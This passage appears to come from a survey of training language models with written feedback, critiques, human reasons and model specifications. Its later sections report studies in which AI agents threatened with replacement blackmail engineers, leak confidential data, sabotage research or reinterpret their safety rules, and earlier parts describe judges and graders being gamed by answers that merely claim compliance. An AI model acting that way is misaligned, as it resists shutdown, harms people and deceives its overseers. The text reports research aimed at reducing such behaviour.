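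In theory, the update should also correct for the model having written y₁ with the critique in its prompt. The correction multiplies the update by π(y₁ | x₀) / π(y₁ | x₀, y₀, critique). This ratio is a product over all the tokens in the answer, so it can become extremely large or small. Song and colleagues left it out, accepting some bias in return for more stable training and better results.

Their second method adds a loss for predicting the critique itself:

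critique loss = −log p(critique | question, answer)

This resembles training a model to write human explanations, except that the text is about the model's own answer. It also gives the model something to learn from when every answer in a group is wrong. The model being trained was Llama-3.1-8B, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. The table shows the quality of first attempts, made without critiques. "GRPO, two attempts" also used critiques in training but did not use either of the new methods.

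| Task | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, two attempts | Learning from second attempts | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
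| Story writing, scored out of 10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Training with critiques in the prompt did not by itself improve first attempts on two of the three puzzles. Both new methods produced large gains on those puzzles and much smaller gains in mathematics. A language model scored the stories, so those results show only that the stories improved by a model's standards.

Song and colleagues also tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Learning from second attempts then worked considerably less well, so the details did matter. But the critic was about 30 times the size of the learner, and none of the baselines trained the learner directly on the larger model's answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from the critic's greater ability at the tasks, which a human commenter may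 not have.

### Whether the credit reaches the mistake

These gains in accuracy do not show that training changed the faulty step. To examine this directly, Maniparambil and colleagues took wrong answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems and measured how the teacher's probabilities changed just after the first error, compared with correct passages in the same answer. Language models marked the errors, and a check using errors marked by people gave broadly similar results. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles, in standard deviations.

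| Added to the teacher's prompt | Size of the change after the error | Probability of the tokens the student wrote there |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | −0.17 | +0.11 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | +0.16 | −0.07 |

A useful signal should be positive in the first column of numbers and negative in the second. The correct solution alone met neither condition, even though GPT-5.2 wrote its critiques from the same solution. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that a model has to search for an error by comparing the answer with the solution step by step. It does this when it writes a critique, but not when it computes probabilities for an existing answer.

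Each critique quoted a faulty sentence and gave a reason why it was wrong. The quotation mostly determined where the probabilities changed, and the reason mostly determined whether they changed in the right direction. On the logic puzzles, the effect on the student's tokens was −0.62 with both parts, −0.47 with the reason alone and −0.16 with the quotation alone. With a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, the full critique gave −0.79, but the quotation alone gave +0.21, making the faulty continuation more likely. For the lesion report, this suggests that underlining the sentence about the border would achieve less than explaining what is wrong with it.

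Finding the error is still difficult for models. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage within five sentences of a real error in 57% to 67% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and Qwen3-1.7B did so in about 20%. All the critics were given the correct solution. In small training experiments, with at most 320 puzzles, critiques improved accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles more than GRPO or the correct solutions did. The model's own critiques produced most of the gain that GPT-5.2's critiques did.

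### Feedback from real users

Of the experiments so far, only ILF trained on comments from people. The closest recent test is *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), which applied SDPO to users' next messages in a conversation. If a model answers a yes-or-no question with "YES, water is wet" and the user replies "I said YES or NO only", the teacher's prompt includes that reply, and the extra words become less likely.

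The researchers used about 14,000 real conversations, selected for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for changes. Qwen3-8B improved modestly on all five main measures. Its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and programming prompts. Training Qwen3-8B on random conversations from the same source produced smaller gains on AlpacaEval and IFEval and slightly reduced its score on the difficult prompts.

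Irrelevant replies did little harm in the examples that Kleine Buening and colleagues examined. When a user received a draft email and then asked "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout the email. An unrelated reply hardly changes the teacher's probabilities, so such cases need no separate filter.

Even here, the users had replied to older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not to the models being trained. In another experiment, the model did learn from replies to its own answers, but a language model played both the user and the judge. Within 200 interactions, the judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 95% of the time. None of these experiments tests what happens when experts comment on a current model's mistakes throughout training. Model critics can write thousands of detailed comments in a uniform format, while the annotators'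 comments for ILF averaged 20 tokens and varied a good deal.

That variety seems to matter. In an earlier study, Scheurer and colleagues wrote the comments themselves and often stated what the revision should contain. A hundred of those comments were enough for ILF to outperform the model that had written the original summaries, but with a hundred from the hired annotators, ILF did worse than that model. The researchers think the difference in the comments may be a significant reason.

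### Feedback that a model cannot use

An accurate comment may still not help. For example, an error message often shows that a program failed but not which decision caused the failure. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) found that SDPO performed worse when the model made only one attempt at each question, which left no successful attempt for comparison. In the paper's method, the teacher first works out what went wrong and keeps lessons from earlier failures. With this addition, training on one attempt per question did better than ordinary SDPO with eight.

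How well feedback works also depends on the model. SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the teacher is the same model as the student, its only advantage is the feedback. It can also get worse during training because it shares the student's weights. When Hübotter and colleagues let the teacher change freely with the student, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy was 36.1%. Keeping the teacher fixed gave 48.8%, and letting it change slowly gave 49% to 51%.

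The teacher does not have to be able to solve the problem, though. Hübotter and colleagues also trained on one very hard programming problem at a time, and SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling without training. On most of the hard problems they tested, the teacher never produced a correct solution before training, even with feedback. Apparently, the feedback only had to make some of the faulty steps less likely.

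A more persistent difficulty is that the teacher must continue from what the student has already written. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) had teachers take over wrong answers at different points and found that they were much less accurate when they took over later. The paper therefore trains on only the first part of a failed answer. In the lesion report, a teacher's probabilities for the final paragraph may have little value if the preceding 400 words all assume a regular border.

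Extra information can also make the teacher a poor example for the student to imitate. *VISTA* (2026) gives examples in which a teacher that has seen the correct solution favours a step that depends on it, or gives low probability to a valid approach that the solution doesn't use. If a doctor's comment mentioned a biopsy result, for instance, the teacher might favour "malignant" in the opening sentence. A student that sees only the photograph could learn to guess "malignant" without learning to find the evidence.

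*Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) studied models that look up information while they reason. The model often did better with feedback in its prompt (the teacher), but training did not reliably carry this improvement over to the model without feedback (the student). The student came to rely on a few templates for reasoning and searching that had little to do with the question, and it could then learn little from comparison with the teacher.

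### Wrong comments

Wrong comments affect some of these methods more than others. ILF selects the revision that best follows the comment, so a wrong comment leads it to select a wrong revision. SDPO moves the student towards the teacher even if the feedback has misled the teacher. The reward in Song and colleagues' first method gives some protection, because a second attempt that follows a bad critique and fails does not become more likely. Their second method lacks this protection, since it trains the model to predict bad critiques as well as good ones. A reliable reward is easiest to obtain in mathematics and programming, where there is less need for human comments.

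Even a capable commenter can be wrong about what a task requires. One task in *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) used base-9 arithmetic, where 8 + 1 is written 10. GPT-5 mini was supposed to comment on the student's answers but struggled to adopt this convention. Preliminary runs gained little accuracy, and the researchers dropped its feedback for that task, partly because its long reasoning made the runs too expensive.

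Users can also give bad feedback on purpose. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' replies may encourage evasive or misleading answers, and that someone could steer a continually trained model towards unsafe behaviour over many conversations. An irrelevant reply has little effect on SDPO because it barely changes the teacher's probabilities. A relevant reply that asks for something harmful can change them a lot, and SDPO has no built-in way to distinguish it from an honest correction.

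## Using written reasons to train the reward model

The methods in the previous section used comments to correct the model that wrote the answer. Developers can also use comments, or the reasons people give for preferring one answer to another, to correct the reward model that scores the answers. A doctor's comment on one report can then change how the reward model scores thousands of others, including ones nobody has read.

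### What a choice between two answers leaves open

Most reward models learn from choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which converts two scores into the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

p(A preferred to B) = σ(reward(A) − reward(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Each probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, and a choice doesn't show what causes that difference.

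In the earlier example, doctors preferred lesion reports that were both more accurate and longer. Suppose the reward is a × accuracy + b × length, and the preferred report is always one unit more accurate and one unit longer. The difference in reward is then a + b. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all make this difference 2, so they all give every recorded choice the same probability, 88%. But a model trained with the weights (0, 2) earns two points for each extra unit of length and nothing for accuracy. If a doctor gives only an inaccuracy as the reason for a choice, that is evidence against those weights.

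Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give a similar example with a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. The annotator always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A reward model that relies only on colour fits these choices, but later favours a small red box over a large blue one. For language models, *R-Align* (2026) names length and formatting as cues that reward models may overvalue.

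The reason still has to enter the loss. Hwang and colleagues represent what the robot did as a vector φ, the task description as θ and the stated reason as ψ, and define the reward as φ·θ. A fixed language encoder computes θ and ψ, so training changes only φ. The method splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ = φ∥ + φ⊥, where φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

One loss term applies the Bradley–Terry model to φ∥·θ alone, so that the stated reason has to account for the choice. In the stricter of two versions, another term penalises differences in φ⊥·θ between the two options. A third term limits how much of the total reward can come from φ∥. In simulated robot tasks, Hwang and colleagues report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other reward models after the misleading correlations changed, and up to twice the performance on new tasks.

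The split does not fully remove the ambiguity. If size and colour agree in every comparison, training could make φ encode colour in the direction of "large" without raising the loss. Comparisons that pair the same reason with other colours would discourage this, and the method makes them easier to use because several tasks can share a reason.

### Training a model to write the reason for a choice

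A language model can also learn from the reason as text. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. DPO computes a reward from the probabilities of the model π that it is training and those of a fixed earlier copy, π₀:

reward(answer) = β × log [π(answer | prompt) / π₀(answer | prompt)]

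Training on choices raises this reward for the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Just and colleagues treat the choice and the reason for it as a pair of observations. By the chain rule of probability,

p(choice, reason | prompt) = p(choice | prompt) × p(reason | prompt, choice)

Taking the negative logarithm gives the usual DPO loss plus a term for the reason:

loss = −log σ(reward(chosen) − reward(rejected)) − γ × log π(reason | prompt, both answers, choice)

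The number γ sets the weight of the reason and was 2 in the main experiments. The added term trains the model to explain a choice already given in its prompt. This resembles the answer-first networks trained on e-SNLI, where the explanation could affect the answer only through shared weights.

In most of the experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct explained the choices in two public datasets and then trained on its own explanations. No person wrote any of the reasons. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of a baseline model trained only on the chosen answers. On one dataset, ordinary DPO levelled off at a win rate of about 60% against this baseline with 9,000 training comparisons. The model trained with reasons reached that rate with 3,000 and eventually exceeded 66%. When compared directly with the DPO model, it won more than 60% of the time on both datasets.

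Some of this advantage may come from brevity. GPT-4o was told to judge which answer was more "helpful, harmless, and concise", and the answers of the model trained with reasons were less than a fifth as long on one dataset. Just and colleagues observe that answers become much shorter when the reasons mention conciseness. Brevity probably does not explain the whole gain, because the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 also rose. Accuracy on trivia questions was slightly higher too, at 35.7% against 34.9% on one dataset and 33.1% against 31.5% on the other.

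The content of the reasons mattered a great deal. When Just and colleagues shuffled the reasons among the examples, the resulting model won less than 1% of its comparisons with the model trained on the original reasons. A model trained on reasons with their meaning reversed won 10%. Both models were probably also worse than the ordinary DPO model, which had lost to the model trained on the original reasons by a much smaller margin. In earlier experiments, random highlights and random words had reproduced much of the benefit of real explanations, but the shuffled and reversed reasons clearly did not.

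A model that writes its own reasons has to guess why the annotator preferred an answer. If the annotator liked an answer because it was longer, the model may write that the answer was more accurate. Just and colleagues' theoretical analysis does not cover this problem, because it treats a reason as a second vote for one of the answers. Such a vote can add at most enough information to remove the uncertainty left after reading both answers, which is one bit if they look equally good and 0.47 bits if one has a 90% chance of being preferred. The analysis leaves out which feature decided the choice, which is the main thing a reward model would need to learn from a written reason.

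### Rewarding a judge for finding the human reasons

Just and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Later work has returned to human-written reasons and uses generative reward models, which are language models that write a critique of two answers before giving a verdict. Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the human choice and 0 otherwise. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a model can often be right by guessing.

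Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, describe a request for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. A human expert preferred one of two answers for four reasons, including that the other exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose the same answer. The critique by o3 contained three of the expert's reasons, but o3-mini's contained none and praised the answer for its emoji and for a heading that claimed the advertisements were under 100 characters. A model trained against a judge like o3-mini could earn reward by claiming to follow the instructions.

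Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared AI models' critiques with the human ones in HelpSteer3, a dataset of choices with written reasons. Even when the verdict was correct, the critique did not adequately match the human one in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers then trained judges with a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a correct one, plus a bonus if the critique also matched the main points of the human one.

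Wang, Liu and colleagues, who used the same dataset, multiplied the two parts instead:

reward = verdict (0 or 1) × match with the human reasons (0 to 1)

The score is highest when the judge lists all the human reasons first. If a person gave four reasons and the judge's first and third points match two of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. Moving the second match up one place raises it to 0.5. Adding unmatched points at the end doesn't lower the score, so the formula does little to discourage padding. Wang, Wang and colleagues used a measure that also counts unmatched points, partly because rewarding only the share of human points found tended to encourage padding.

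The table shows the effects of the multiplied reward. The first two rows measure the judges, and the last row measures a language model trained against a judge.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human reasons | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Points that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| Creative writing score of the trained model | 41.1% | 62.0% | 69.1% |

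Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons less like human ones, even though its verdicts improved. Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own critiques. When they rewarded both, the larger of their two judges averaged 84.6% on two benchmarks, compared with 80.3% when they rewarded only verdicts. The gain was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter judge of Wang, Wang and colleagues. Its scores on seven benchmarks average 63.4% (the paper reports 64.8%), compared with 61.6% without the bonus.

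Human reasons help partly because comparing two critiques is easier than checking one. On 49 critiques that Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was correct, and 86% when it compared the critique with the human one. Most preference datasets contain no human reasons, so the researchers trained another model to predict the bonus for examples without them. In one test, this worked about as well as having human critiques for all the data, but only if they kept updating the predictor as the judge's writing changed.

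Agreement with human reasons measures how plausible the judge's reasons are. The better verdicts suggest that the judge used the reasons it had learned to write, but it could still choose an answer for its length and then list points that a person would have made. In either case, it scores only the finished answer, without information about how the other model produced it.

### Updating the grader during training

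These reasons all come from a fixed collection, but a model's answers change as it learns to score highly, so the reward model has to score kinds of answer that nobody has explained. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, therefore collected new comments during training. They were interested in tasks where an expert can give good judgements, but only a small number of them, while reinforcement learning may need a hundred thousand.

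The experiments had two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment and wrote a detailed plan for the best first experiment. In place of a human expert, a stronger language model wrote a long critique of each output and scored it out of 100. This model was Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. The cheap grader that supplied the training rewards was based on the same model as the writer.

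Ye and Benton first trained each writer directly on the expert's scores, which raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They took these increases as the achievable gain and measured every other method by the share it recovered. Training with an uncorrected grader recovered 8% for stories and 39% for plans before over-optimisation set in, usually within a few hundred steps.

In the version that corrected the grader through its prompt, the loop worked as follows:

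1. The expert critiques a sample of the writer's current outputs.
2. A strong model compares ten of these critiques with the grader's own and writes a scoring guide, or rubric. It does this 10 to 20 times, and the three rubrics whose scores agree best with the expert's become the new grader.
3. The writer trains against the grader for 50 steps.
4. The expert scores 100 new outputs. If its scores have not fallen significantly, training continues. If they have, the loop starts again with fresh critiques.

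The checks matter because over-optimisation was hard to reverse. But the checks and the choice of rubrics used up most of the expert samples. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round, and later rubrics did little to raise the expert's scores. Giving the grader complete examples of the expert's critiques mostly worked no better.

In the other version, Ye and Benton fine-tuned the grader to write critiques and scores as the expert would. These graders were robust enough that Ye and Benton could update them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps without first checking for over-optimisation. The table shows each method's share of the achievable gain and how many fewer expert samples it needed than direct training on the expert's scores.

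| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics in the prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fewer critiques | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

For the plans, rewriting the rubrics worked no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may gain less from explicit scoring instructions.

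To find out whether the critiques mattered, they trained another story grader on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the largest fine-tuned version. The writer over-optimised against it within 200 steps after every update. A grader trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on both, recovering about 80% of the gain. The first comparison is flawed because the score-only grader gave its score directly, while the others wrote a critique first. Some of their robustness may come from reasoning before scoring, regardless of what the expert's critiques contained.

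Critiques of the writer's newer stories also helped. Ye and Benton restarted the story writer's training from the beginning with graders from different rounds. Graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain, but the first-round grader did not. It had seen critiques only of the untrained writer's stories, while the later graders had learned from the kinds of story a writer produces once it has started to exploit its rewards.

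Ye and Benton also looked for a way to predict whether a grader would work. If a training step changes the probability of each answer in proportion to the grader's advantage for it, then

change in expert score ≈ step size × average of (expert score × grader's advantage)

The expert's score should therefore rise as long as the two sets of scores are positively correlated for answers to the same prompt. In practice, this correlation helped to choose between similar graders but was poor at detecting over-optimisation, because the estimates mostly predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. One possible reason is that a score can collapse suddenly when answers become incoherent or too long.

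These results do not show how well the method would work with feedback from people. The same language model supplied the feedback and measured the result, and its critiques were probably more uniform than those of human experts. Ye and Benton studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. Even the fine-tuning that used the least feedback began with 3,000 critiques. Writing that many would take 150 hours at three minutes each, the time annotators needed for a brief comment on a Reddit summary, and a detailed critique of a research plan takes much longer.

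### Letting a person check the learned reward

Explanations can also go from the model to the person. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023), an agent explained the reward it had learned so that a person could accept or reject the explanation. The agents were small programs in simulated worlds, and they explained the reward by attributing it to a few named features.

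For instance, a self-driving car might learn from ranked examples of driving in which the driver always stops for a person walking dogs, and no dog appears alone. A reward for stopping only when a person and dogs appear together fits these examples as well as a reward for stopping whenever there is a person or a dog. A car that learned the first reward might not stop for a stray dog.

To check the reward, the tester picks a situation from the data, such as the person with dogs, and the car reports its reward and how much each feature contributed. A low attribution for "dog" reveals the problem even though the data contain no stray dog. If the tester rejects the explanation, the car presents one from another reward that fits the data, and the tester picks the better of the two. The tester can also supply the correct attributions directly. The car then updates its beliefs about the reward R,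 given the ranked examples D and the feedback C:

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) × P(D | R) × P(R)

If a reward's explanations conflict with the feedback, P(C | R) is zero and that reward is eliminated. The process repeats until the car's explanations pass every test.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, its gradient is the list of weights, so one correct set of attributions reveals the whole reward. Choosing between two explanations gives less information. If the explanations are random, each choice halves the space of possible rewards on average, and seven choices eliminate 99% of it. Real explanations may not be random in this way.

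The study compared three kinds of attribution in five simulated worlds. Gradients show whether a feature raises or lowers the reward in one situation, and LIME estimates the same from many similar situations. Saliency maps show only the size of the effect. The table gives the average reward each agent earned in new situations when the feedback consisted of choices between explanations.

| World | No feedback | Gradients | LIME | Saliency maps | True reward known |
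|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Planning a safe route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −5.07 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 29.34 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Around dogs, the car performed much worse with saliency maps than with no feedback. It learned that dogs were important, but not whether stopping for them was good or bad. Adding more ranked examples did not solve the problem, because they came from the same kinds of situation.

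The method makes strong assumptions about the tester. Mahmud and colleagues require someone who can reason about rewards and tell which features make a situation good or bad, though the tester need not foresee a stray dog. Their analysis also assumes that the tester always chooses correctly, and that the tester and the agent judge the similarity of explanations the same way. A single mistaken choice could eliminate the intended reward, since the update gives zero probability to any reward that conflicts with the feedback. These assumptions are easier to satisfy with five named features than with a reward model for language, where an attribution may cover thousands of words. A written explanation may also not be faithful, so a tester who approves it because it sounds right has not checked the reward.

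## Teaching a model the reasons behind its rules

A doctor's reason for preferring one lesion report to another applies mainly to those two reports. Developers also have to decide how a model should behave in situations nobody has written an example for, which they set out in a model specification. OpenAI's version, the Model Spec, covers conflicting instructions, risky situations, sensitive topics, and defaults for honesty and style (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Anthropic, which develops Claude, calls its specification a constitution.

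Specifications differ in how much they explain. The diagnostic assistant's specification might contain only the rule about referring doubtful lesions, or it might also explain the danger of missing a melanoma. If a patient describes a mole without sending a photograph, it is unclear whether the rule applies, but the danger of missing a melanoma is still a reason to refer the patient. One objection to including reasons is that reasons and values are too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations, and that a longer list of explicit rules would work better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) observe that developers have mostly settled such questions by philosophical argument, and propose to settle them by experiment.

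### From a specification to training data

A specification is a single document, and a model that trained on it alone would see each reason in only one wording. Developers therefore have language models expand it into a large corpus. People write the specification, but nearly all the text that the model trains on is synthetic. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic does this with Claude's constitution:

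1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. It splits each type into subtypes, for instance a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. This gives several thousand subtypes.
3. With the constitution in its prompt, Claude writes several documents of each subtype.
4. A new instance of Claude compares each document with the constitution and rewrites it where necessary.
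5. Claude scores the documents for consistency with the constitution, and the developers discard those that score badly.

The prompts ask for text that might have appeared on the internet in a world where the constitution was well known. They also ask that some documents criticise the constitution and that none invent facts about the outside world. The corpus eventually exceeded 300 million tokens. The model learns from this corpus by predicting each next token, as in pretraining. Developers call this stage midtraining because it usually comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

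Developers can also turn a specification into conversations. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, a model answers questions with the specification in its prompt and an instruction to consider it while reasoning. The developers keep the answers and reasoning traces that comply with the specification, remove the specification from the prompts, and fine-tune a model on the resulting conversations. This teaches the model to reason about the rules without having them in its prompt. They then train it further with reinforcement learning. *SpecAlign* (2026) points out that specifications change as policies change, and that translating each new version into training data by hand is slow and expensive. Its method generates the data directly from the specification.

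### One set of demonstrations, two values

Li and colleagues used cheese preferences to create an ambiguity like the one in the skin archive. Their demonstrations were chats in which an assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. An assistant could have these preferences because it values affordable things, because it values American things, or simply because it likes cream cheese.

The researchers wrote two specifications that explained the same preferences differently, one by affordability and the other by American values. They expanded each specification into a set of documents, trained a copy of Llama 3.1-8B (a small open model) on each set, and fine-tuned both copies on the same chats about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, which the chats had not covered. The other copy endorsed more pro-American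 positions on economic and cultural questions.

A preference for cheap things and a preference for American things explain the chats about cheese equally well. The documents can determine which preference the model learns from those chats, because they change the weights from which fine-tuning starts. They therefore act as the prior in Hase and Bansal's framework.

The documents also described the values, so the models might have learned them from the documents alone rather than from the chats about cheese. To check this, Li and colleagues trained models on the documents and then on general instructions, without the chats. These models showed the intended values less strongly, so the chats contributed.

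### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues then tried the method on agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. In the tests, an agent working for a company learns from its messages that it may be replaced, and it can prevent this by leaking confidential information or endangering an employee. Researchers call such behaviour agentic misalignment. The specification for this experiment explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why "the ends justify the means" is a poor principle for a model with limited knowledge. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

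The fine-tuning data consisted of short conversations without tools, so the tests were quite unlike the training data. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions. The baseline reproduces the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, in which the model trains on conversations that include reasoning traces.

| Model | Before training | Deliberative-alignment baseline | Documents, then conversations |
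|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to these results. The combination also outperformed the baseline when the conversations contained no reasoning traces, which helps developers who want to avoid training on the traces so that they can monitor them.

The comparison is less one-sided than the first row suggests. The baseline leaves out the reinforcement learning that completes deliberative alignment, and on the newer model it already removed most of the harmful actions. Li and colleagues also varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, with the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. On Qwen3-32B, the combination needed about a tenth as many conversations as the baseline for a similar result, although this doesn't count the additional training on documents. With enough conversations,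 both approached zero harmful actions, so the advantage may disappear in developers' much larger training runs, or the test may have become too easy to show it. These scaling experiments used one training run per setting, while the main results average four.

### Reasons compared with more rules

To test what a specification should contain, Li and colleagues wrote three versions with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many sub-rules. For the diagnostic assistant, sub-rules might require a referral when the photograph is blurred or when the lesion has grown. The second and third versions were equally long, and the researchers generated the same amount of training data from all three, so the quantity of text cannot explain the differences in results.

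Both additions reduced the rate of harmful actions. They also reduced what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. The table shows how often this happened.

| Specification | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and sub-rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

Reasons had a clear advantage on Qwen2.5. On Qwen3, little misuse was left to remove, and the two additions differed by only two percentage points. A plausible explanation for the advantage is that a reason limits how far a model can stretch a rule. An assistant might argue that a lesion is not "doubtful" because the patient sounds calm, but a missed melanoma would be just as harmful.

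### Refusals, reasons and advice

Anthropic's work on agentic misalignment began with Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and in unfamiliar agentic situations the model apparently relied on what it had learned from stories about AI during pretraining. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

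The most obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios. Claude generated tens of thousands of situations in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically. The researchers used a language model to check that the AI resisted the temptation in each of about 10,000 responses. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on these responses, with surprisingly little effect.

The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, and removed the instruction before training. The most effective version of the instruction described an AI that acknowledges uncertainty, opposes deception, and argues openly against rules it finds unjust but leaves the final decision to people. The resulting responses discussed the ethics of the situation at greater length. The table gives average rates of misaligned actions in three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone,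 sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, correct refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, refusals with ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only comments on it. In one conversation, the user is a security architect for a power grid where staff must approve any automatic defence that affects more than 10% of the network. Attackers have been exploiting the approval delay, and he asks how far to raise the threshold. Claude declines to name a number because it doesn't know enough about the grid and because the decision belongs with the people responsible. It then suggests ways to speed up approval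 without giving the automatic system more authority.

The advice data resembles the tests much less than the other scenarios do, but 3 million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of those scenarios. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment. Training on scenarios that resemble the test can also improve test results without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

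The reasons in these datasets appear in the reply a user would read. Kutasov and colleagues switched off the separate reasoning traces. Language models wrote all the conversations, and humans again contributed the constitution, along with instructions for the generator.

At rates of around 1%, the tests can no longer distinguish between good methods. The scenarios are also contrived, with an email that reveals both the threat to the AI and the means of blackmail. The models finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so they cannot have memorised them, but a low rate is still little evidence of how they would respond to temptations that nobody has thought to test. Anthropic also devised the scenarios, wrote the training data and ran the broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues say that a zero on these tests does not guarantee safety in other situations.

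### Reasons or better writing

The fall from 15% to 3% does not by itself show that reasons matter more than correct actions, because the two sets of responses differ in more than their reasons. The extra instruction was to be honest, respect rules and defer to people, and it may have changed the tone, the thoroughness and the alternatives the AI suggested. The plain refusals also contained some reasons. In one, an AI that inspects fishing boats declines to sabotage a competitor because doing so would compromise its integrity.

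Another experiment points to the same difficulty. As the last step in producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response with the relevant section of the constitution in its prompt. Leaving out this step raised the rate of misaligned actions from about 1% to 19%, which was hardly better than with no training. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%. The unrevised responses already discussed ethical dilemmas, and a model had written them under instructions to follow the constitution. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the revision, which could have improved the reasons, the recommendations and the writing at the same time.

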